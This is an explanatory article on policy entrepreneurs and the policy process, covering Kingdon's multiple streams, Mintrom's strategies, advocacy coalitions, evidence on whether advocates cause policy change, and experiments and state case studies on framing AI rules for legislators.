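# Policy entrepreneurs and the making of rules for advanced AI

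## What a policy entrepreneur is and how policy windows open

A policy entrepreneur is a person or organisation that invests time, money or reputation to bring about a new policy, from inside or outside government. The American political scientist John Kingdon made the term popular with his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of why the US federal government takes up some problems and not others. Scholars have since applied the idea to health, education, climate policy and many other fields. Most binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) date from the 2020s. Some policy entrepreneurs have pushed for stricter duties on the companies that build the systems, and others for lighter duties or none.

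Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs by what they do rather than the post they hold. They may be elected or appointed officials, interest group staff, or researchers. Kingdon, quoted in Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (2019), distinguishes them by their "willingness to invest their resources" in the hope of a later return, much as a business founder does. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, list three functions: policy entrepreneurs find an unmet need and choose a solution for it, take on the personal, political or economic risk of introducing that solution, and build a team to push it through.

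Risk is the part of this definition that best distinguishes entrepreneurs from people in similar roles. A lobbyist who presents a client's position for a fee may be very effective, but risks little on the outcome. An elected sponsor puts their name to a bill and steers it through committee, often after someone else has thought of it, drafted it and found the votes. An expert adviser answers officials' questions and can do the job well whichever answer they adopt. Any of the three can become an entrepreneur by doing more than the role demands. Kingdon distinguished entrepreneurs from *typical* politicians, officials and interest group leaders, so a senator can be an entrepreneur on one bill and an ordinary sponsor on the next.

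It is hard to say whether a salaried advocate at a well-funded organisation counts as a policy entrepreneur, because it is not obvious what that person would lose by failing. Mintrom accepts that an organisation can qualify if it consistently trains and supports staff who promote new policies. He also ties the term to disrupting the status quo, which would include a company that campaigns for a new law to displace stricter ones but exclude one that only defends existing law.

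### Three streams and a window

Kingdon based his multiple streams framework on the "garbage can" model of organisations, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, problems, solutions and decision makers move about separately and meet partly by accident. Kingdon's framework has three streams, and he offered it as an alternative to the textbook picture in which officials notice a problem, gather the options and pick the best one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that he designed it for situations of ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

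The problem stream holds all the issues that compete for officials' attention. Officials can attend to very few of them, and a problem's size does not determine whether it is one of those few. Statistics can push an issue up the list, and so can a focusing event, which suddenly draws attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines focusing events narrowly, as events that are rare, do harm or point to greater harm, concern a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same moment. Petridou and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance that an event will focus attention on a problem. Much also depends on problem framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, because it influences who sees the issue as their concern.

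Proposals develop in the policy stream. Specialists float an idea, others object and amend it, and over years or decades it "softens" into something that enough of them can accept. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from organised interests and the national mood. Its timing doesn't depend on whether anybody has a proposal ready.

A policy window is the short period in which the three coincide. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, points out that the solution has to exist before the attention arrives. Once a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Advocates therefore keep a detailed proposal ready, wait for a problem it can plausibly answer, and join the two while politicians have a motive to act. This joining, which Kingdon called "coupling", is the entrepreneur's main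 job.

Tobacco control shows how these parts work together. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking kills, but Cairney argues that the evidence was only part of why policy changed. Campaigners also appealed to concern about harm to children, estimated the economic cost, set the right to clean air against the right to smoke, and spoke of an "epidemic". The framing also affected who would decide, since health ministries deal with epidemics while trade and treasury departments deal with valuable commodities. In Scotland, campaigners recast a ban on smoking in public places as a matter of public health, which the Scottish Parliament controls, rather than workplace safety, which London controls. Cairney at first thought this was one of many such moves to a friendlier venue, but did not find another in ten years. Ready-made proposals also had limits. Most countries signed up to the same package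 of measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but few had the domestic political conditions to carry it out, and results have been very uneven.

Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that circumstances do more than individuals to open a window. Cairney finds more room for individuals in smaller systems, where one actor may reach all three streams. With London's road congestion charge, the mayor both framed the proposal and was the audience for it. Some windows are also predictable. A quantitative study of Canadian politics suggests that elections are the most frequent source of windows, so planning for an election makes more sense than waiting for a disaster. An open window may produce only a vague commitment, as when British governments embraced "prevention" in public services without settling what it meant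 in practice.

The framework's vocabulary is easy to borrow and misuse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the literature on it, but only 334 whose abstracts said they applied or tested it. An earlier review criticized scholars for using the same terms with different definitions. The analysis also risks being circular, because after a law passes, an analyst can always find a window that preceded it, and whoever was closest to the process can look like the entrepreneur who used it. The framework is more useful when analysts can also use it to identify windows that opened and closed without any policy change.

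### Mintrom's five strategies

Kingdon explains when change is possible. Mintrom, a political scientist at Monash University, focuses more on what entrepreneurs do, which he groups into five strategies: framing problems, using and expanding networks, working with advocacy coalitions, leading by example, and scaling up.

Framing works because every problem has several attributes, and the ones advocates emphasize determine who pays attention. Mintrom's example is Ken Livingstone, the former mayor of London, who did much to create the C40 group of large cities working on climate change. Climate policy had looked like a matter for national governments. Livingstone presented cities as the central actors, which gave other mayors a part to play, and argued that many cities already had practical measures that others could copy quickly.

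Policy entrepreneurs gain knowledge from their networks, but different contacts help at different stages. Mintrom and Sandra Vergari found that ties to people in other jurisdictions helped entrepreneurs win legislative consideration for an idea, while ties in and around their own government got it enacted. A study of local fights over hydraulic fracturing in New York state found that entrepreneurs with more allies in the municipal network tended to succeed more often. Those who wanted to change the status quo benefited especially from bringing in new information.

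The size of a coalition shows how much support a proposal has, and its composition shows how broad that support is, so an unlikely ally can weaken an opponent's argument. Mintrom's longest example is Robert Klein's campaign for stem cell research in California. In 2002 the state explicitly permitted research on human embryonic stem cells but provided no new money. Klein, a lawyer by training who had made a fortune in state-funded low-income housing, sought the money through Proposition 71, a ballot measure that passed in 2004. He persuaded existing coalitions to coordinate, and universities that stood to gain from the funding helped to write the text. He also told voters about his son's diabetes, which made the measure matter to families with no interest in research policy.

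Leading by example means putting a proposal into practice before any law requires it. Decision makers fear the consequences of untried policies, and opponents exploit that fear. A working model reduces the perceived risk by providing evidence that the proposal is feasible. American advocates of deregulation relaxed the oversight of infrastructure industries before they asked legislatures to change the law, and foundations paid for pilot schemes in health insurance and early education. A successful model can also make legislators look out of touch, so that they start to worry about the consequences of not acting. This strategy has a weakness that matters for AI, where companies have published voluntary safety policies. If those policies work, opponents can argue that no law is necessary.

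Policy entrepreneurs scale up a change by using one jurisdiction's experience as a model and as evidence for others. Livingstone did this when he brought more cities into C40 and linked it to other advocacy organisations. The tobacco convention illustrates that a borrowed policy still needs a policy window to open in the place adopting it.

Mintrom wrote the article as advice for people who want to do this work, and its main cases are successes. He does not rank the five strategies, and he holds that all policy entrepreneurs use them to some degree. If he is right, failed campaigns presumably used them too, so finding all five in a campaign is little evidence that they caused the result. Showing whether entrepreneurs make a difference at all requires other evidence.

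### What holds a coalition together

Paul Sabatier, of the University of California, Davis, developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last for decades. He defined an advocacy coalition as people in different positions (officials, interest group leaders, researchers, journalists) who share a set of beliefs and coordinate their activity over time. They work within a policy subsystem, his term for the community of specialists on one subject in one territory, such as water policy in California.

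Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sorted the beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, liberty and equality, or the proper role of government; they form in childhood and hardly change. Policy core beliefs apply these to a whole subsystem, for instance on how serious its problems are and whether markets or governments should deal with them. Secondary beliefs cover detailed rules, budgets and local conditions. They change most easily, and bargains tend to be possible at this level. Around Lake Tahoe, for example, people who want to develop land and people who want to preserve it have different policy core beliefs, but they might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe.

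The "devil shift" is the claim that people remember defeats better than victories, and so come to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they are. Participants' accounts of how the other side won should therefore be read with some caution. Another claim is that coalitions seldom bring about major change by argument alone. The original hypothesis was that major change required a shift outside the subsystem, such as a new governing coalition or a change in public opinion. Sabatier and Weible later added two other routes, a shock within the subsystem and a negotiated agreement.

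The framework holds that shared beliefs keep coalitions together, so it also implies that "coalitions of convenience", whose members have only a short-term interest in common, should have no lasting effect on policy. Klein's campaign fits this claim a little poorly, given the universities' financial stake. Pechmann and Hinkel challenge it more directly. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) summarises their argument that studies in this tradition have concentrated on beliefs about the good of society and neglected material interests such as money and political influence. They propose also counting "material beliefs", which are aimed at short-term benefit for the actor or the actor's group.

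The claim may also depend on the age of the field. Ingold, Wiget and colleagues (2023), in *New issues on the agenda*, note that Sabatier's framework suits mature subsystems. In a new one, most actors have not formed clear beliefs, coalitions are loosely defined, and some scholars speak of coalitions of convenience. AI offers a fair test because groups with quite different worries have backed the same bills. If Sabatier is right, those alliances should break up, or the laws they win should not last.

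### How well AI fits

In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) made an early attempt to apply both frameworks to the risks of advanced AI. They complained that researchers had proposed many policies but hardly asked how governments come to adopt any. The essay is a broad survey that ends with a long list of questions. It has no case study of its own and leaves out international governance.

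Several features of the field favour entrepreneurs. Perry and Uuk observed that parts of AI risk policy had no established coalitions, so early movers might shape the field before sides formed. Legislators short of time and expertise follow a few trusted colleagues and specialists, which gives those few unusual influence. No single institution is obviously responsible for AI, either. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that cross statutes and oversight offices in health care, labour and education, and rival descriptions of AI as a productivity tool, as public infrastructure and as a security risk. A skilled advocate can influence both how an issue is described and which institution handles it while these are still unsettled. In a small example from Perry and Uuk, campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press while they talked about "armed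 quadcopters", and a great deal after they renamed them "slaughterbots" and released a short film.

The idea of a focusing event fits AI less well. Perry and Uuk give the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, which set off much discussion of AI, especially in China. But the victory injured nobody, so it does not meet Birkland's definition. Many AI events are similar, being striking demonstrations or product launches without victims. Perry and Uuk also thought the public had little incentive to organise around AI risk because it seemed remote, abstract and uncertain, even though one survey they cite found that 82% of Americans favoured careful management of AI and robots. Gaikwad and colleagues similarly argue that organised parties rarely form around present-day harms when the damage is diffuse.

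Kingdon describes proposals gaining acceptance over years or decades, and Sabatier studies change over a decade or more, but AI law has moved faster. US states had one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024, by the count that Gaikwad and colleagues cite. Some rules have also been short-lived. A 2024 federal memorandum told agencies to notify people when they used AI and to let them opt out, but its April 2025 replacement dropped both duties. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. An entrepreneur who waits ten years for a window may find that the proposal describes a technology nobody uses any more, while one who gets a rule adopted early may have to campaign for it again.

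AI probably differs most from the older cases in who holds the expertise. Sabatier sees researchers as central to policymaking because technical information can shift beliefs. In AI, many of the people who best understand the most capable systems work for the companies the rules would bind. Perry and Uuk were already worried that some firms dismissed concerns about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) out of self-interest, and they compared the possible damage to the tobacco industry's effect on smoking research. The same firms have the money, contacts and working models that Mintrom's strategies require, and some scholars now call them "super policy entrepreneurs".

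## How researchers test whether an advocate made the difference

When a major policy changes, people often credit the advocates who campaigned for it. Gwen Arnold, a policy scholar at the University of California, Davis, observed in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?* (2021) that researchers had seldom tested such claims on large numbers of cases. Judging an advocate's contribution requires comparing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the advocate. Researchers have tried to make that estimate by comparing many states or towns and, more recently, by running experiments.

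### Comparing states and towns

*Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (Mintrom, 1997) is an early large comparison that examines the spread of school choice as an idea across the 48 contiguous US states from 1987 to 1992. Mintrom surveyed members of each state's education policy elite by mail and, from their answers, identified entrepreneurs promoting school choice in 26 states. Mintrom then used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet acted is to act in a given year. The presence and activity of entrepreneurs made legislatures significantly more likely to consider school choice and to approve it, even after controls for rival explanations.

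The survey is the weak point because people remember winners better than losers. Respondents in a state that passed a law could probably name its champion more easily than respondents in a state where a similar person tried and failed. Entrepreneurs may also prefer states where legislators already seem receptive. Either tendency would produce a correlation between entrepreneurs and laws even if the entrepreneurs achieved nothing. Mallinson and Jansa add that researchers often do event history studies while a policy is still spreading. Using 83 policies that at least 42 states adopted, they showed that key results depend on the study's timing.

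Joel Vallett avoided the memory problem by using an advocate's travel record. Erin Merryn campaigned across the country for Erin's Law, a policy on teaching schoolchildren about sexual abuse. Vallett (2021) counted 39 states that Merryn visited between 2011 and 2019, and 35 that adopted the law. In *The Diffusion of Erin's Law* (2021), an event history analysis of the 30 adoptions up to 2017, states she had visited were more likely to adopt the law than states she had not. The effect looks fragile, at least in the version Vallett presented as *The Importance of the Policy Entrepreneur in Policy Adoption* (2018), where the estimate for visits only just reached statistical significance. He read a model coefficient of 0.313 as a 31.3% rise in likelihood, which is not what such a coefficient normally measures. Merryn also did not choose states at random, and an advocate with limited time has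 good reason to visit states where a legislator is already willing to sponsor the bill.

Arnold, Nguyen Long and Gottlieb (2016), in *Social Networks and Policy Entrepreneurship*, studied the fight over hydraulic fracturing (fracking) in New York state, which had entrepreneurs on both sides. In 2014 they surveyed the clerks of 1,539 municipalities, asking who had been most active locally in trying to limit fracking and who in trying to facilitate it; 31% replied. For 56 municipalities, they had enough local newspaper coverage to map which people had appeared together at hearings, meetings and rallies. All 56 had an anti-fracking entrepreneur, and 35 also had a pro-fracking one. Between 2008 and 2012, 27 of the 56 passed at least one policy against fracking and six passed at least one in favour.

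Because this sample contains many failures, it can show what distinguished the winners. Opponents of fracking did better where the local network was loosely knit. Their estimated chance of success was 79% in the least cohesive network, 40% in an average one and 24% in the most cohesive. Opponents also did better when they had ties to people with few other connections, which Arnold and colleagues take as a sign that the opponents were bringing newcomers into the debate. Successful supporters of fracking had ties to people who were already well connected. The difference makes sense if challengers need new people and ideas while defenders of existing practice need only a few decision makers, though six successes are weak evidence for any claim about the pro-fracking side.

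The estimated chance of an anti-fracking policy also rose with the share of activists in the network, from 25% where there were none to 84% where the share was highest. But that result lost statistical significance when Arnold and colleagues excluded places whose entrepreneurs became active only after the period in which the study counted policies. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell which way causation ran. Activists may have opened up closed networks, or they may have picked towns where the networks were already open. And since every municipality in the sample had an anti-fracking entrepreneur, the study compares more and less successful entrepreneurs and provides little evidence of what a town would have done without one.

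### Experiments with legislators

In an experiment, the people an advocate approaches are chosen at random, so a preference for receptive audiences cannot explain the result. Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each of them on four bills drawn at random, using a one-page research report and a short discussion. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports that the briefings raised cosponsorship 60% above its usual rate. The research on one bill was critical, and that briefing lowered both cosponsorship and votes for the bill, so legislators seem to have responded to the content and not just to the attention.

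The 60% increase was small in absolute terms. Zelizer said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that it took about 20 briefings to win one cosponsor. Winning cosponsors also doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. One of the bills would have stopped student officer trainees from losing part of a state scholarship. Few politicians would oppose that in public, but the bill still failed because it cost money. However, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, which draws on this experiment and a second one a year later, Zelizer found that the effect spread, as legislators also took cues from colleagues who had received a briefing. Zelizer warned that the spread would probably be much weaker on contested issues, where legislators already know more.

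Unlike most policy entrepreneurs, Zelizer was working for the legislators' own caucus. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether outsiders could also influence legislators. In the Southern legislature, a caucus staffer and a citizen advocate gave the same information about veterans' bills to different legislators, chosen at random. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. Three further experiments in a Northern legislature, with a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association, also detected no effect. In the last of these, the association's president asked legislators to post support for student aid on Twitter, and none did.

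These results count against the idea that a well-informed outsider can persuade legislators simply by explaining a bill, but they do not rule out a modest effect. The experiment assigned only 24 legislators to the citizen advocate, and the three Northern experiments relied on emails and some letters, which members may have ignored. Camp and colleagues also point out that their lobbyists acted late, when the bills' content was largely settled. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding which problem to take up or drafting the text. Policy entrepreneurs do much of their work at that stage, and no experiment has yet randomised a whole campaign, including the years of coalition building and the choice of when to act. The experiments do suggest that an advocate may gain more by convincing a trusted insider to carry the message than by delivering it personally.

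### Why success stories mislead

Most writing on policy entrepreneurs consists of case studies, and scholars usually choose a case because something changed. Studies of new laws alone miss the campaigns that failed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, instead followed 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, regardless of the outcome, and found that the status quo usually held. Defenders of the case studies can reply that the better ones do include failures. Mintrom's study of school choice covered states that never passed it, and more than half of the anti-fracking entrepreneurs studied in New York got no policy.

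Identifying entrepreneurs after the event causes a second bias. Petridou and colleagues observe that scholars often fall back on individual action when structural factors fail to explain a change. Even careful fieldwork tends to find entrepreneurs by reputation. For *Policy entrepreneurship for transformative governance* (2024), Arnold, Ludwick and colleagues interviewed 50 people in eight US cities about flooding, and asked whether anyone stood out as a champion of particular measures. They concluded that cities with champions had more capacity for radical change, especially where other resources were short. However, the interviews that identified the champions also supplied a measure of the city's capacity, so an interviewee who admired a colleague could have made both the colleague look like a champion and the city look more capable. Arnold, Klasic and colleagues accept that existing ways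 of identifying entrepreneurs have problems. They tried an alternative in a study of gas drilling in Pennsylvania, where they listed candidates from local news coverage and then surveyed them.

News coverage also misses some advocates. Fewer than half of the anti-fracking entrepreneurs whom New York clerks named appeared in the networks that Arnold and colleagues built from newspaper coverage. Some of the others presumably worked in private. Researchers who reconstruct a campaign from press reports will therefore tend to credit people who spoke at hearings over those who redrafted the text.

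Crediting one person also hides the work of others. A bill may need a drafter, a funder, a legislative sponsor and a group that can fill a committee room, and it might fail without any one of them. Each could then truthfully say that the law would not have passed without them, and their shares of the credit would add up to far more than the whole. Camp and colleagues mention the related "piranha problem", which is that party leaders, donors, constituents, journalists and lobbyists cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same legislator. Defenders of the policy entrepreneur concept can answer that its definition already includes team building and covers organisations, but then "the entrepreneur succeeded" may mean that 20 people did.

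Crises make it harder to tell whether an advocate made the difference, because the crisis itself pushes governments to act. Petridou and colleagues compared three fast-burning crises and three creeping ones, looking at whether entrepreneurs had acted ahead of events or in reaction to them. They used the cases to generate hypotheses about when entrepreneurs succeed, so the same cases cannot be used to test them.

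Researchers also tend to assume that the change was good. Vallett praises Merryn's passion and boldness but notes that Merryn offered little analytical support and no guarantee that the law would prevent abuse. Thirty-five adoptions are evidence of influence over legislatures, but not of whether fewer children came to harm. The definition of an entrepreneur also doesn't exclude less comfortable examples, such as one that Petridou and colleagues take from another scholar, in which George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to make the case for invading Iraq.

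Scholars inside the field now make several of these criticisms. The editorial to a 2025 symposium, *Theoretical Advances in the Scholarship of Policy Entrepreneurship*, asks researchers to challenge the assumption that entrepreneurship is good, to identify entrepreneurs more rigorously, and to stop measuring them with a yes or no. It also introduces papers that look beyond a policy's adoption, including one on how the public behaves while a policy is carried out and another on experts who persisted in reorganising Sweden's fire and rescue services.

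### Four questions for judging a case

None of this research supplies a formula for dividing up credit. It does suggest four questions to ask about any campaign:

1. Was the idea already moving? If officials or other groups were pursuing the same policy before the advocate arrived, the advocate may have hastened it or merely joined it.
2. Did the text change as the advocate asked? A specific clause that matches an advocate's earlier proposal is better evidence than the passage of a law on the same subject.
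3. What happened in similar places without the advocate? If they adopted much the same policy at much the same time, something else was probably responsible.
4. Do opponents and officials tell the same story? Campaigners have reasons to exaggerate their part, and so do funders. Opponents may exaggerate it as well, because of the "devil shift", so the most useful witnesses are those with nothing to gain from the answer.

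New York's fracking bans illustrate these questions. The obvious candidates for credit are Helen and David Slottje, two lawyers from Ithaca who travelled from town to town advising officials on how to use their land-use powers to keep drilling out. In December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a statewide ban. By then, local policies had blocked drilling on about 63% of the New York land above the Marcellus Shale, a huge gas-bearing rock formation, and some observers argued that the towns had in effect made the decision for him.

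Opposition to fracking was already under way. Cuomo's predecessor had imposed a moratorium in 2008, and more than 200 groups formed to fight the practice. They turned to local government only because the state's review was so slow. Using local zoning to keep out drilling was a newer idea. The state had normally regulated oil and gas, and some municipalities had to write their first zoning rules before they could exclude drilling. So the Slottjes have a better claim to credit for the legal route than for the opposition that made towns want it.

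The text of the fracking measures gives mixed evidence of the Slottjes' influence. Arnold and colleagues found about 287 local policies against fracking from 2008 to 2012, and counted a municipality as a success if it passed even one. But the total includes resolutions of concern, rules about road damage from heavy trucks, and outright bans. Only the measures that used land-use powers to keep drillers out match the Slottjes' advice. A stricter test would compare their drafts with each town's law. The state ban matches their advice less well, because a statewide ban makes town zoning unnecessary.

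The comparison with other places is suggestive at best. Of the 56 municipalities with a known anti-fracking entrepreneur, 48% passed a policy against fracking, while only about 14% of municipalities statewide passed a fracking policy of any kind. But all but one of the 56 sit above gas-bearing shale, and a town with no gas has little reason to legislate. Arnold and colleagues did not compare shale towns that the Slottjes visited with similar ones that they did not, which would have been more informative. One other US state had also banned fracking, with less local lawmaking on the subject than New York, so local campaigns on New York's scale were evidently not necessary for a state ban.

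The town clerks are fairly good witnesses, because they take the minutes and most have no campaign to promote. Their ratings of each entrepreneur's success correlated strongly with whether the municipality passed the policy the entrepreneur wanted, at 0.66 for opponents of fracking and 0.72 for supporters (1 would be a perfect match). But a clerk who knows that a ban passed will tend to rate its champion a success, so the ratings are better evidence that the ban passed than that the champion caused it. Clerks also can't say what influenced the governor, which would take testimony from officials in Albany. This evidence suggests that the Slottjes and other local campaigners deserve some credit for the spread of town bans, but it doesn't prove that any of them brought about the state ban.

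## Experiments on describing AI risk to legislators and the public

An advocate can present the same AI bill as a way to protect jobs, prevent discrimination, compete with China or avoid human extinction. The successful campaigns that Mintrom describes cannot show whether a different framing would have failed. Since 2021, researchers have directly tested how legislators and the public respond to different descriptions of AI. Their results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things. A person may click on a link without becoming worried, and many people who worry about AI and want governments to regulate it take no action.

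### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether legislators want expert information about AI more than anecdotes, as one might expect for a technical subject. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Each office was randomly assigned one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had one version framed around economic and technological competition and another framed around ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police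 wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether an office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties.

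Both percentages are relative, so their practical value depends on how many offices respond to a plain introduction. If 1% do, a story brings 3.4 extra responses per 1,000 emails and expert information brings 2.8. If 10% do, the gains are 34 and 28. As a rough guide, when the same researchers later invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey on AI, in December 2021, 129 took part, or just under 2%. At that rate, a story would win about six extra responses per 1,000 emails and expert information about five. The true gains were probably larger, since a survey takes more effort than a click. Even a small gain may be worth having, because adding a story or expert information doesn't make an email cost more to send.

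The design may also make both approaches look more effective than they are. The control email linked only to an organisation's website, while the others offered something specific to read. Part of the increase could come from having a definite topic, whether an advocate presents it as a story or as facts.

Clicks also measure attention rather than support, since a staff member may open a fact sheet out of curiosity or to prepare the case against it. Stories in particular can attract attention but reduce support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five email trials on substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender told a story about their own experience or motives. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that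 stories could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

According to Social Science Space, emails from constituents in New Hampshire raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by an estimated 20 percentage points on critical votes. Those constituents could vote the legislators out and asked them to support a specific bill, whereas a think tank sent the AI emails and did not ask for a vote. This difference fits Camp and colleagues' evidence that the messenger can matter more than the message.

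The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few legislators had used a chatbot or heard from lobbyists on both sides of an AI bill. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more with the emails, which suggests that the effect shrinks as legislators gain experience. If so, the same emails would probably draw less engagement today. Offices in well-staffed legislatures also engaged more, so email outreach tends to reach legislators who already have the most staff support.

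### Whether Congress follows the public

Advocates can also try to reach legislators indirectly, by getting the public to talk about an issue. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for this influence in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. The data consisted of 4,895,518 public messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles on the subject. Schiff used keywords to identify messages about innovation, ethics or international competition, and compared how the weekly totals changed.

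Congress usually posted about 6.7 messages on AI a week. When public messages rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly total varies), Congress posted about 1.5 more, or 22%. A rise of one standard deviation in messages from Congress went with only 2.4% more public messages, so the public seems to have led more than it followed. The link from public to Congress was almost as strong for messages about innovation alone, at 20%. It was 13% for ethics and 4% for international competition, neither statistically significant.

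Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on how much attention Congress pays to AI ethics. The figures are too imprecise to show much more than that. Congress posted only about two messages a week on the topic, so a real effect would have been hard to detect, and an uncertain estimate of 13% is not clearly different from one of 20%. A news event could also have prompted the public and Congress to post in the same week. In addition, people who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to be typical voters.

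Over the three years, the share of Congress's messages about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost none to roughly half. Among the Twitter users representing the public, it rose only from 5 or 6% to about 8%. These users therefore probably did not put ethics on Congress's agenda. Researchers and advocacy groups are more likely to have done so, though Schiff did not test their influence separately.

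Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, found that broad statements about ethics in early US AI policy often failed to become specific proposals, perhaps because the available solutions were technically difficult or politically unacceptable. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had reached the agenda before the policy stream contained a ready solution.

### Subsystem shopping in the states

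Some state legislatures passed AI rules in these years, and the debates show how a change of description can affect both a bill's chances of passing and its content. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combined the survey of 129 legislators from 44 states with four case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

In the survey, the two parties agreed on general aims. Some 96% of legislators supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. Given a choice between two views, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. The parties differed more on methods. Formal regulation was the choice of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. The parties also differed on particular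 uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats but 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. Republicans were overrepresented, making up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment shows how sponsors could build on this general agreement. In these assessments, software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could discriminate by race. Some legislators disputed this, and a representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said the existing cash bail system was the real source of unfairness. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, and his allies then emphasised transparency, arguing that the public should at least be able to see how the software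 worked. They dropped a requirement that developers show their tools to be free of bias. The final bill, which gave the public access to the documents behind the software with no exception for trade secrets, passed unanimously.

Chaney's main ally was Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurance companies. These companies earn money only when courts require bail, and risk assessment could reduce the number of defendants who needed it, so Clayton had a commercial reason to influence the bill. He helped to draft and amend it and testified for it. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also helped by telling the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested once they saw it as addressing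 part of a wider problem with government software.

Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A new issue such as AI has no settled policy subsystem of its own, so advocates can attach it to whichever existing one offers the best prospects, or try to create a new one. This resembles venue shopping, in which advocates move to a friendlier institution, as Scottish anti-smoking campaigners did. In Idaho, however, the same legislature would have decided either way. Chaney and his allies changed what its members thought they were deciding about, from criminal justice, on which the parties have fixed positions, to the government's use of technology, a subject on which they had no fixed positions.

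Colorado passed two laws on AI a year apart, which makes them useful to compare. In 2021 legislators debated a bill on how insurers use AI to set prices. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. The debate centred on racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and public schools won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had argued against the insurance bill. All six academic witnesses supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

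Jacobson and colleagues argue that adding schools to the bill kept it from becoming another dispute about policing, and that academics helped because both parties were willing to listen to them on specific questions. Either could be right, but the two bills differed in too many ways to tell. One regulated private companies and the other mainly public bodies. The insurance industry has lobbied for a long time, while Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that testified in 2022, was founded only in 2017. The study also relies largely on hearings and votes, which cannot show whether the sponsors included schools as a strategy.

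Illinois shows how bipartisan agreement on AI rules could break down. In 2019 both parties backed a law that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Under a 2021 amendment, employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires. The amendment imposed no fee and had no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

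Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the first agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a notice requirement because it was cheap and implied that using AI to hire people was acceptable, while Democrats could treat it as a first step towards stronger rules. This difference became visible when someone proposed the next step. They say bipartisanship also narrowed because AI became linked to issues on which the parties already disagreed, and because AI companies' lobbying became better organised.

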